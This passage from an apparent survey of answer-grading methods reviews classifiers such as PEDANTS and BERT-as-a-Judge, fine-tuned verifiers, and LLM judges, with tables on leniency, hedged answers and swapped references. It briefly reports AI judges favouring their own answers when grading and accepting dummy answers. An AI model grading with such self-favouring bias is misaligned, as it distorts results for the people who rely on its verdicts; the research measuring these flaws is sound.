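Quiz organisers have spent decades deciding which answers to accept, and contestants complain when the decisions are inconsistent. Li and colleagues adapted the rules of the National Academic Quiz Tournaments, the television show *Jeopardy!* and the EfficientQA competition. They dropped rules that make sense only for people, such as those on pronunciation, leaving seven rules.

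| Rule | Question | Reference | Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other names for an entity | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | Correct |
| 2. Numbers and dates | How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | Wrong |
| 3. Less detail | Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | Correct |
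| 4. More detail | When did Morales launch his policy? | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | Correct |
| 5. Meaning over shared words | Which group has the higher likelihood of brain damage? | group A | group B | Wrong |
| 6. Irrelevant or inaccurate information | What is the capital of France? | The capital of France is Paris | Paris is the largest city in France | Wrong |
| 7. Correct answers missing from the references | When did the Golden State Warriors win the championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | Correct |

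The PEDANTS classifier is much simpler than BEM. It consists of logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the sum into a probability. One predicts the type of question, such as who, when or how, and another predicts which of the seven rules applies. A final regression combines these predictions with the answer's F1, precision and recall and with the words in the question and both answers.

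In effect, PEDANTS learns how much word overlap to require for each kind of question. "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". "Joseph Biden" is correct because it is another form of the person's name, but "2021" is wrong because the question asks when Biden became president and the rules require an exact date.

The training data combined BEM's 9,090 examples with 3,989 that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate the rules. GPT-4 was unreliable on numbers and dates, for instance treating "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent, so Li and colleagues checked 300 of its examples by hand, most of them for the rule on numbers and dates.

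In tests on eight datasets with human verdicts, GPT-4 was the most reliable evaluator overall. PEDANTS did better than a fine-tuned neural classifier like BEM on short answers and worse on longer ones. PEDANTS takes one minute to evaluate 10,000 answers on an ordinary processor. The neural classifier takes five minutes on a graphics card, and GPT-4 takes 140 minutes and costs $120.

PEDANTS agreed with humans most often on alternative names for entities, at 90%, and least often on numbers and dates, at 75%. In a sample of 30 errors on numbers and dates, more than 80% occurred because it failed to match formats such as "Feb, 2018" and "02/2018". A date parser would fix these errors more easily than further training. PEDANTS also can't connect words that were absent from its training data, such as "cold" and "chilly", so it has to rely mostly on word overlap to compare them. The results for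 each answer type depend on PEDANTS's own prediction of which rule applies. It assigned none of the test answers to rule 7, so the tests don't measure how well it handles correct answers missing from the reference set.

An earlier version, *CFMatch*, takes up less than a megabyte and does not separately predict question type or rule. Its hardest test used 371 *Jeopardy!* responses on which the show had reversed its first ruling. CFMatch agreed with the final ruling on 36.4% of them, compared with 31.5% for exact match and 27.5% for a BERT classifier trained on BEM's data. But 68.5% of the responses were correct, so accepting every response would have outperformed all three evaluators.

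### Verifiers for long responses

Since 2025, developers have also fine-tuned generative language models, usually called verifiers, to grade complete responses, including any reasoning before the final answer. Verifiers work much like prompted LLM judges but are trained for this one task.

For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 19 language models to 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and humans checked every test label. To cover a wide range of answer styles in the training examples, the researchers took real responses and reworded the sentence that states the answer in more than 1,000 ways, such as "The most appropriate answer is B". They also replaced mathematical answers with equivalent expressions.

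They then tested xVerify on seven benchmarks that were not in its training data, using answers from all 19 models, including four whose answers were not used in training.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on familiar benchmarks | Accuracy on unseen benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks, short answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| xVerify, 7 billion | 97.5% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
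| xVerify, 32 billion | 97.4% | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 96.4% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| JudgeLM, 33 billion | 51.8% | 46.0% | 66.7% |

xVerify does only slightly worse on unseen benchmarks, and even its smallest model nearly matches GPT-4o. JudgeLM was trained to score response quality, and that skill evidently does not carry over to checking answers against a reference. The test is less informative about unseen formats, because Chen and colleagues applied the same kinds of rewriting to the training and test data.

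xVerify does much worse on hard cases. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, started from more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed about the verdict. They also discarded those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts. Human annotators labelled what remained, and after further filtering this left a test set of 2,817 responses. The three xVerify models they tested were 79% to 81% accurate on it. That is not comparable with 96% on ordinary answers, since the filtering removed the easy ones. But xVerify had no part in the filtering, so its drop cannot come from selecting cases that xVerify in particular gets wrong.

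Liu and colleagues' own verifier, CompassVerifier, did better, particularly on answers with several parts. The table gives F1 for the label "correct", which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. This F1 does not measure word overlap.

| Type of answer | GPT-4.1 | xVerify, 8 billion | CompassVerifier, 7 billion | CompassVerifier, 32 billion |
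|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| Short text | 64.7 | 28.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Several sub-questions | 44.7 | 51.3 | 75.0 | 89.2 |
| Sequence | 43.3 | 35.3 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

CompassVerifier has an advantage here because its training data came from the same pipeline and targeted error patterns that the annotators had found. On the hard part of VerifyBench, a test set from another group, its lead over xVerify was smaller, with scores of 88.1% and 83.2% for models of similar size.

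Under one rule in Liu and colleagues' error patterns, a response needs to give only one of the listed answers unless the question asks for several. Other rules concern style. A response counts as correct if it starts with a wrong answer and corrects it, but not if it abandons a correct answer. A multiple-choice answer counts even if the response sounds very unsure. Truncated responses and refusals get a third label, "invalid", as do questions with defective references.

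Verifiers can also depend on the prompt they were trained with. When Liu and colleagues used VerifyBench's prompt instead, CompassVerifier stayed above 86% accuracy, but xVerify did not follow the instructions at all, so they could not report a score for it. A verifier therefore needs retesting after marking rules are added to its prompt.

### BERT-as-a-Judge and the cost of extracting answers

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues returned to a small model that reads text but does not write any. They collected answers to 15 tasks from 36 language models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The tasks covered multiple choice, mathematics, and questions about a given passage. They prompted each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer.

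They first measured how many percentage points pattern-based extraction lowers accuracy when the model omits the marker and when the extracted text does not match the reference. The next table gives both results.

| Model and type of task | Lost because extraction failed | Lost or gained in matching | Average change in rank among 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | 13 places down |
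| Llama-3 70B, passages | −0.1 | −18.3 | 6 or 7 places up |
| Gemma-3 27B, passages | 0.0 | −28.7 | 2 places down |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | 18 places down |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | 6 places up |

The same model can lose 30 points on one group of tasks for ignoring the format and still rise in the ranking on another because other models lose more. Models that follow the format can also lose points. Gemma-3 27B almost always included the marker on passage questions, but the text after it was often too wordy to match.

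Stricter instructions are not a good solution because they can change whether models answer correctly, as well as how they express their answers. When the models had to give only the final answer, with no reasoning first, their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.6% to 43.1%.

The classifier, BERT-as-a-Judge, has 210 million parameters and reads the whole response, so it does not need to extract anything. It was trained on about a million answers from seven of the tasks. Another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled the training and test data. Eleven people checked 3,212 of its labels and agreed with 97.5% of them.

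| Task | Used in training | Pattern-based grading | Gemma-3 12B as judge | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-v2 (passages) | Yes | 72.3% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| HotpotQA (passages) | Yes | 75.6% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| CoQA (passages) | No | 67.0% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP (passages) | No | 77.0% | 92.5% | 88.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | No | 92.5% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| ASDiv (mathematics) | No | 89.2% | 96.3% | 95.1% |

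The classifier beats pattern-based grading on all six tasks. Compared with Gemma-3 12B, a model more than 50 times its size, it does better on the two passage tasks in its training data but worse on the two that were not. Some of its advantage therefore seems specific to the training tasks. New answering models affect its accuracy less than new tasks do. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed all answers by certain models from the training data, accuracy on those models' answers fell by at most three points and usually by less than one.

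Applying the classifier only where extraction fails saves computation but gives up most of the benefit on passage questions, where accuracy is 75.2% compared with 89.2% for the classifier alone, because most errors on these questions occur after the pattern has found an answer. Removing the question from the classifier's input lowers accuracy on passages by five points, a larger effect than for BEM. The choice of threshold makes little difference over a wide range.

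Answer format still has some effect on the classifier's accuracy. The main experiments used only prompts that asked for the fixed ending, but a further test covered free-form answers. On passage questions, the classifier trained on fixed endings was 84.3% accurate on free-form answers, while a version trained on free-form answers reached 91.6%. The free-form version scored 85.8% on fixed endings, so it is the safer choice if the style of future answers is unknown.

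A more serious limitation is that one model labelled both the training and the test data. BERT-as-a-Judge may have learned Nemotron's mistakes and received credit for repeating them, an advantage that the prompted judges lacked. If $A_S$ is the accuracy against the machine labels and $\rho$ is the rate at which these agree with humans, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate the accuracy against human labels as

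$$A_H = (2\rho - 1)A_S + 1 - \rho$$

For passage questions, this formula lowers 89.2% to about 87%. It assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to Nemotron's, which is doubtful because the classifier was trained on Nemotron's verdicts. Humans disagreed with about 3% of the labels on passage questions. In the worst case, the classifier copied all of these mistakes while a competing judge sided with the humans each time, and the comparison would be off by about six points. An error that large would not erase the classifier's eight-point lead over Gemma-3 12B on SQuAD-v2, but it could erase the one-point lead on HotpotQA.

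## Language models judging short, long and hedged answers

An LLM judge can read an answer of any length and apply a marking rule it was never trained on, which makes it a natural choice for evaluating systems that answer in sentences. Unlike an equivalence classifier, it usually has no special training for grading.

The judge has to find the answer in the reply, compare it with the reference, and decide whether anything else in the reply matters. Answer style can interfere with each step. The examples below are invented replies to the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", for which the reference answer is "George Eliot".

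| Step | Reply that makes it harder | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | Readers often guess Charlotte Brontë, but the novel is George Eliot's. | Taking Brontë as the answer |
| Compare it with the reference | It is the best-known novel by Mary Ann Evans. | Missing that the two names belong to one person |
| Decide about extra claims | George Eliot, who published it in 1850. | Overlooking the false date, or penalising it under a rule that ignores such details |
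| Decide about hedging | I'm not certain, but possibly George Eliot. | Treating doubt as a wrong answer |

If the reply is just "George Eliot", the judge only has to compare it with the reference answer. Many judge prompts require a one-word verdict, so researchers can't tell from a wrong verdict which step failed and have to infer it from the pattern of errors.

### False statements in long answers

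Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of LLM judges on this task in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open. Ten of the systems retrieve passages and give short answers. The other two are versions of InstructGPT that answer from memory. The zero-shot version was given only the question, while the few-shot version was also given 64 example questions with answers, which presumably steered it towards the dataset's terse style.

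Two annotators checked all 1,490 distinct answers using a search engine, and a third settled their 202 disagreements. InstructGPT also judged whether the candidate answers were correct, given a prompt with the question, the reference and the candidate. The table shows five of the 12 systems, with BEM, the classifier trained on SQuAD answers, for comparison.

| System | EM | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | Humans |
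|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 65.8% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

The judge gave 11 of the 12 systems a lower score than the humans did. The exception was zero-shot InstructGPT, which it ranked first, nine points ahead of the few-shot version that the humans preferred.

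The false long answers that the judge accepted are enough to explain the reversal. Humans rejected 86 of the zero-shot answers, and Kamalloo and colleagues found that 47 of these contained unsupported claims. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, for instance, the model wrote a detailed answer about Jack Nicholson, who won a year later. The judge accepted 30 of the 47. Had it rejected them, its score for the zero-shot version would have been 67.1%, slightly below the few-shot version's 67.8%.

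As a judge, GPT-4 accepted only nine of the 47, but it rejected almost as many correct answers as InstructGPT did. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had marked wrong, GPT-4 rejected 137 and InstructGPT 149. Both judges had particular trouble with list questions, ambiguous questions and questions with wrong reference answers, where the reference is a poor guide to what is correct.

A second experiment used 444 questions from a 2002 competition, with regular expressions (patterns that can match many wordings) as reference answers. The judge did not overstate the zero-shot version's score, though it still scored that version higher than the few-shot one. How much a judge inflates a fluent system's score evidently depends on the questions.

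### One judge, five answering systems

The five systems in EVOUNA give answers that range from very terse to fairly wordy, so the verdicts on them allow a closer look at length. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, which introduced the dataset, used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, as its judge. The prompt asked for a yes or no on whether the answer was correct "according to the question and golden answers".

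The two error rates in the table can be calculated from the human scores and the judge's precision and recall. The paper prints two conflicting sets of human scores, and only the set used here is consistent with the judge's precision and recall. All figures except answer length are for Natural Questions.

| Answering system | Average length in tokens | Agreement with humans | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Score by judge | Score by humans |
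|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 4.8 | 93.6% | 6% | 8% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 84.1% | 17% | 13% | 58.8% | 65.5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 82.2% | 19% | 14% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | 39.9 | 80.9% | 20% | 15% | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| BingChat | 49.7 | 69.5% | 35% | 12% | 54.1% | 79.9% |

The judge rejected 6% of FiD's correct answers and 35% of BingChat's. As a result, it ranked FiD first and BingChat last, while the humans ranked BingChat first and FiD fourth. The judge did better on TriviaQA, but it still agreed with the humans more often on FiD's answers (95.7%) than on BingChat's (80.9%).

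Different people graded different systems, and one annotator graded all of BingChat's answers. Some of the gap could come from that annotator being unusually lenient. But a second person agreed with 95.5% of the verdicts in a sample of 500 BingChat answers, so leniency can explain only a small part of the gap.

The judge was also less accurate on longer answers. It correctly judged 90% of answers with up to 35 tokens, 71% of those with 36 to 70, and 40% of those with more than 175. The long answers may have come from harder questions, so length is probably not the only cause.

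BingChat's formatting also caused trouble. Its replies came with source lists, and some ended by asking whether the user wanted to know more. The researchers deleted these closing questions before measuring the 69.5% result, because the judge might have answered them instead of grading.

### Prompts for long answers

The researchers then tried four other prompts with the same judge, again on Natural Questions.

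| Prompt | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | BingChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, yes or no | 93.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| Ignore background information | 93.9% | 82.9% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 65.7% |
| Verdict first, then a reason | 89.6% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 64.3% | 55.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then a verdict | 90.2% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 80.4% |
| Four graded examples | 93.1% | 84.5% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 75.3% |

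The human annotators were told to grade only the direct answer and ignore any explanation after it. A similar instruction made the judge slightly worse at grading every system except FiD. The judge apparently needed help finding and comparing the answer, which this instruction did not provide.

Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised agreement on BingChat's answers by 11 points, while asking for a reason after the verdict lowered it by 14. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason that comes after the verdict cannot improve it. This explains the lack of a gain, but not why agreement fell below its level with no reason at all.

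Step-by-step reasoning did 3.4 points worse on FiD's short answers, but it is still the better choice for comparing these five systems because it reduces the gap between FiD and BingChat from 24 points to 10. The entailment method of Yao and Barbosa, which first rewrites each answer as a plain statement, reduces the gap to about four points.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. Kamalloo and colleagues used text-davinci-003 both to answer NQ-Open questions and to grade the answers. Their judge accepted 77.1% of the model's zero-shot answers, while the EVOUNA judge accepted 58.8%. The samples of questions differed, and the EVOUNA researchers removed questions whose answers change over time. But a sample of 301 questions has a margin of error of only about five points, so much of the 18-point difference probably comes from the prompts. The InstructGPT judge that Lee, Lee and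 colleagues ran on the EVOUNA answers was also too lenient, and rarely rejected a correct one. The same model can therefore be too strict or too lenient with long answers, so neither tendency can be assumed of LLM judges in general.

### Leniency

Thakur and colleagues tried to keep answer style from affecting the experiment. Nine models answered 400 TriviaQA questions after seeing five short example answers, and the chat models also had instructions to use only a few words. Eleven LLM judges then graded the answers. Human graders followed written guidelines that allowed true additional details and chatty openings such as "Thanks for asking this question!". The human graders agreed almost perfectly, with an average Scott's pi of 0.96 between each grader and the majority.

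The best judges were Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, both with a pi of 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 0.87. Llama-2 70B scored 0.69 and Gemma 2B 0.26. Containment match scored 0.64, higher than several of the judges.

Some style differences remained despite the instructions. The chat version of Llama-2 13B matched a reference exactly on just one question in 400.

| Answering model | EM | Containment | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3 70B | Humans |
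|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, base | 56.0% | 60.0% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama-2 13B, chat | 0.3% | 46.3% | 59.0% | 64.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama-2 70B, base | 63.8% | 68.0% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2 70B, chat | 36.3% | 59.5% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 58.3% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 91.5% |

Humans also scored the chat versions below the base versions, so style does not entirely explain the chat versions' low exact-match scores. But the three best judges all overrated the 13B chat model, GPT-4 Turbo by 2.5 points, Llama-3 70B by 7.5 and Llama-3.1 70B by 8.3. On the other eight models, all three were within 4.3 points of the human score.

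To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge applies the marking rule properly with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it ignores the answer's correctness and responds "correct" with probability $P_+$. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$a = (1 - P_c)\,P_+, \qquad b = (1 - P_c)(1 - P_+)$$

and solving for the two probabilities gives

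$$P_c = 1 - a - b, \qquad P_+ = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

$P_+$ is above 0.5 whenever the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers than it rejects of correct ones. It was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. Among the judges with a pi above 0.6, only JudgeLM was strict, at 0.19. The formula is best read as a summary of the errors. Its two unknowns can reproduce any pair of error rates, so a good fit is no evidence that judges actually guess this way.

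$P_+$ is a useful summary of a judge's leniency, and it can also be calculated for the EVOUNA judge. The error rates above give a $P_+$ of 0.57 on FiD's answers and 0.25 on BingChat's, so the same judge was slightly lenient with FiD and very strict with BingChat. A leniency figure therefore holds only for the kind of answers on which it was measured.

A lenient judge can still score models lower than humans do. GPT-4 Turbo did this for seven of the nine models, because most of the answers were correct and even a low rate of false rejections affected many of them.

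Containment, a weak evaluator, was good enough for ranking the nine models. It understated every score by 10 to 22 points, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo's ranking and 0.93 for Llama-3 70B's. However, all nine models had been told or shown how to answer briefly, and containment is less dependable when systems differ more in style, as happened on EVOUNA.

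Thakur and colleagues also tested the judges with dummy answers. Several judges rejected some answers that were copied word for word from a reference. When the answer to every question was "Yes" or "Sure", some judges accepted many of these answers, most notably Llama-2 70B. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge given an irrelevant answer may grade one of the references instead. These tests need no human labels, and they catch failures that can be missed when looking only at an average agreement rate.

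### More or less than the reference

Extra words around an answer and extra items within it are separate problems for a judge. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested three judges on four reading-comprehension datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP. Eight models answered the questions after reasoning step by step. The judges saw the question, the source passage, the reference answer and six graded examples.

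On 1,288 answers, the verdicts of Qwen 2.5 72B had an average correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts, compared with 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.40 for F1 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.22 for exact match. For yes/no verdicts, this correlation equals Cohen's kappa if both graders accept the same number of answers, so Qwen was about as good as the best judges on TriviaQA.

Qwen's correlation with humans was 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names, but fell below its average to 0.35 for questions about someone's job. People often have several jobs, and the candidate answer can list more or fewer of them than the reference answer.

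| Reference | Candidate | Humans | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| actor | Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer | Wrong | Correct |
| professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician | hip hop artist | Wrong | Correct |

The actor question asked which profession two people shared, so the longer list is wrong unless both did all five jobs. The judge apparently accepted it because it contained the reference answer, without checking the other jobs. In the wrestler example, it accepted an answer that gave only one of three jobs. The job result is based on only 72 answers to nine questions, so the true correlation could be quite different, but the judge's instructions made both kinds of mistake more likely. Under those instructions, an answer was correct if it matched the reference or was a valid alternative, and there was no rule for extra or missing items.

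Ho and colleagues also checked whether judges favour their own answers. Among answers that failed exact match, they counted those that the answering model accepted when acting as judge but all six other judges rejected. The share was 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1% for the three other models tested. A judge has less room for this bias when it has a reference answer than when it compares two essays.

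### Hedged answers

A cautious system may write "I'm not sure, but it was George Eliot". To measure how judges treat such phrases, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took 2,000 EVOUNA answers by GPT-4 and BingChat and made two more versions of each, one with an expression of certainty, such as "I am confident that", and one with an expression of doubt, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". The phrases came from the 20 most common of each type in language-model output. GPT-4o inserted them, and people corrected unnatural results. The factual claim stayed the same, so a judge that assesses only correctness should give all three versions the same verdict.

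The table shows the results of two judges on GPT-4's answers, 84.4% of which humans had accepted. Each score combines the judge's acceptance rates on correct and wrong answers.

| Judge | Measure | Neutral | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Correct answers accepted | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | Wrong answers accepted | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | Resulting score for GPT-4 | 88.5% | 82.0% | 42.3% |
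| Llama-3 70B | Correct answers accepted | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | Wrong answers accepted | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | Resulting score for GPT-4 | 85.0% | 83.8% | 81.2% |

A few words of doubt in GPT-4's answers cut its score by more than half with the small judge and by about four points with the large one. The smaller drop could still change the order of two systems of similar quality if only one of them hedges. Hedging made both judges less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, so the fact that they accepted fewer wrong answers doesn't mean they judged more accurately.

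Expressions of certainty also lowered acceptance, though less than expressions of doubt did. Perhaps any unusual phrase interferes with judging, and doubt lowers acceptance further. For correct BingChat answers, doubt lowered the small judge's acceptance rate from 92.4% to 66.6%, but the large judge's only from 94.6% to 93.1%.

All five judges in the study, including GPT-4o, were sensitive to such phrases, though larger models were less so. Human graders were not, and based their verdicts on the content. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better. The experiment is easy to repeat with any judge, since it only requires rewording answers whose labels are already known.

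A hedged answer such as "Possibly George Eliot" still commits to one name, unlike "George Eliot or Charlotte Brontë" or a refusal such as "I don't know". Judges can confuse these too. In Thakur and colleagues' error analysis, a residual category of about 11 wrong answers included an apology for not knowing. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 20% of the answers in this category and Llama-3 70B rejected 40%. A grading scheme that labels unattempted questions separately, as SimpleQA's does, needs to distinguish clearly between hedged answers and refusals.

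Grading errors can in turn lead systems to withhold answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines systems that state how likely their answer is to be correct and give it only if that confidence is high enough. Developers often use graded answers to adjust the stated confidence, then keep the adjustment with the lowest Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness.

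In a pilot with 141 answers, exact match rejected 42% of the correct ones, which made the system seem less reliable than it was. The adjusted confidence was better than the original by 0.239 Brier points when scored against exact-match labels, but worse by 0.103 when scored against human labels. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the adjusted system would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 answers, and only eight more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the loss under human labels shrank to 0.017, which could be chance, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

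### Judges in 2026

Feng and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, grade a sample of 998 EVOUNA answers against the references. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of these answers, and 384 were labelled correct or incorrect. The annotators did not see the references, so an answer could count as correct even if no reference mentioned it.

| Evaluator | Error on wrong answers | Error on correct answers |
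|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek, correct or incorrect | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The errors are the average score an evaluator gave to wrong answers and the average amount it deducted from full marks for correct ones. For yes/no verdicts, these correspond to the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

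Across the five systems' Natural Questions answers, the GPT-3.5 judge of 2023 accepted about 12% of the wrong answers and rejected 20% of the correct ones. DeepSeek accepts 3% and also rejects 20%. The unchanged rejection rate does not necessarily mean that judges are no better at recognising correct answers, because the human standard has changed. The 2023 labels measured agreement with the references, and Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks wrong are factually correct. A judge that follows the references faithfully will reject most of those.

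During development, a yes/no judge falsely accepted five of 624 answers and falsely rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. On the subset of answers from the pilot, its two error rates averaged only 4.6%. These results also suggest that current judges have closed most of the gap for short factual answers with good references.

The error rates above combine results for all the systems, so they don't show whether BingChat's wordy answers still cause more evaluator mistakes than FiD's terse ones. Even BingChat's answers average only about 50 tokens, and Feng and colleagues say long-form answers are untested.

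FactForm, their own evaluator, makes the judge report on the separate steps instead of giving one overall verdict. The judge fills in a form with fixed options, in this order:

1. whether the reply commits to an answer;
2. how the answer relates to the references, for example equivalent, less specific, or only part of what was asked;
3. whether a short note of facts from Wikipedia, prepared without seeing the answer, supports it;
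4. whether the judge's own knowledge supports it;
5. whether the reply contains a false statement about the very thing asked.

A program turns the choices into a score. A reply with no real answer gets 0, and one that offers several candidates gets 0.25. A match with a reference gets 1, regardless of the note. A false statement about the thing asked reduces the score to a quarter. The judge also estimates how likely a careful fact-checker would be to accept the answer, and this estimate has a 10% weight in the final score.

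The form states explicitly how to mark extra claims. FactForm would probably give full marks to "George Eliot, who published it in 1850", because the question did not ask for the date. The EVOUNA guidelines also accept this answer, but Thakur and colleagues' guidelines reject it because the date is false.

FactForm cut the error on correct answers from the yes/no judge's 19.8% to 8.2%, but raised the error on wrong ones from 2.7% to 7.3%. Part of the gain comes from the note of added facts. Giving the ordinary judges the same note lowered their average error by almost two percentage points, but FactForm's was still about two points lower. FactForm costs about $0.0034 per answer with two runs, four times as much as an ordinary judge. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the model, its average error was no lower than the ordinary judges', so the improvement may not carry over to every model.

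Judges can also decline to score an answer. In Feng and colleagues' earlier experiments, some graders could respond "cannot judge", and 79% to 89% of the answers they marked this way were correct, so dropping such cases from a benchmark would remove mostly correct answers. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of answers with the ordinary prompts, but only 0.1% with FactForm, where every path through the form ends in a score.

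## When the judge's own knowledge disagrees with the reference

Language models learn many facts in training, and these can influence a judge's verdict even when the prompt contains a reference answer. Sometimes they help the judge accept a correct answer that the reference omits. In an example from the 2023 study by Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, the reference for a former name of Beijing is "Peking", and a judge can use facts about the city's early history to accept "Jicheng" as well. But learned facts can also lead a judge to reject an answer that matches the reference, because they conflict with the reference.

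### Grading against a swapped reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong references. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. Each question had its original reference $r^o$ and a wrong replacement $r^s$. A language model wrote a full-sentence candidate answer to match each reference, $c^o$ and $c^s$, and people checked the results. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four combinations, shown here for the question of who played the Elephant Man in the film.

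| Reference | Candidate names | Verdict the judge should give |
|---|---|---|
| John Hurt ($r^o$) | John Hurt ($c^o$) | Correct |
| John Hurt ($r^o$) | Dwayne Johnson ($c^s$) | Incorrect |
| Dwayne Johnson ($r^s$) | John Hurt ($c^o$) | Incorrect |
| Dwayne Johnson ($r^s$) | Dwayne Johnson ($c^s$) | Correct |

The intended verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference, so someone who had never heard of the film could get all four right. Let $\hat{y}_i^{a,b}$ be the judge's verdict on question $i$ with reference $r^a$ and candidate $c^b$, and $y_i^{a,b}$ the intended verdict. The judge's accuracy with one type of reference, and the gap between the two types, are

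$$\text{ACC}^a = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{b \in \{o,s\}} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{a,b} = y_i^{a,b}\right], \qquad \text{RPAG} = \text{ACC}^o - \text{ACC}^s$$

RPAG stands for "reference-polarity accuracy gap". It is zero for a judge that follows wrong references as faithfully as right ones.

Lee and colleagues chose the replacements in several ways:

- A random swap uses another answer from the same dataset with the same entity type, such as a different person or number.
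- A plausible swap uses a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to resemble a genuine mistake. Lee and colleagues kept it only if none of the judges believed it.
- A popularity swap replaces a person with one of the 50 most viewed or 50 least viewed people from PopQA, going by Wikipedia page views.
- An evaluator-knowledge swap uses the judge's own answer to the question, in cases where that differs from the original reference.

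The 13 judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, two of which reason at length before answering. All used the SimpleQA grading prompt. The table shows the accuracy of six of them on SciQ, where the drops were largest.

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: swapped reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
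| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 98.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

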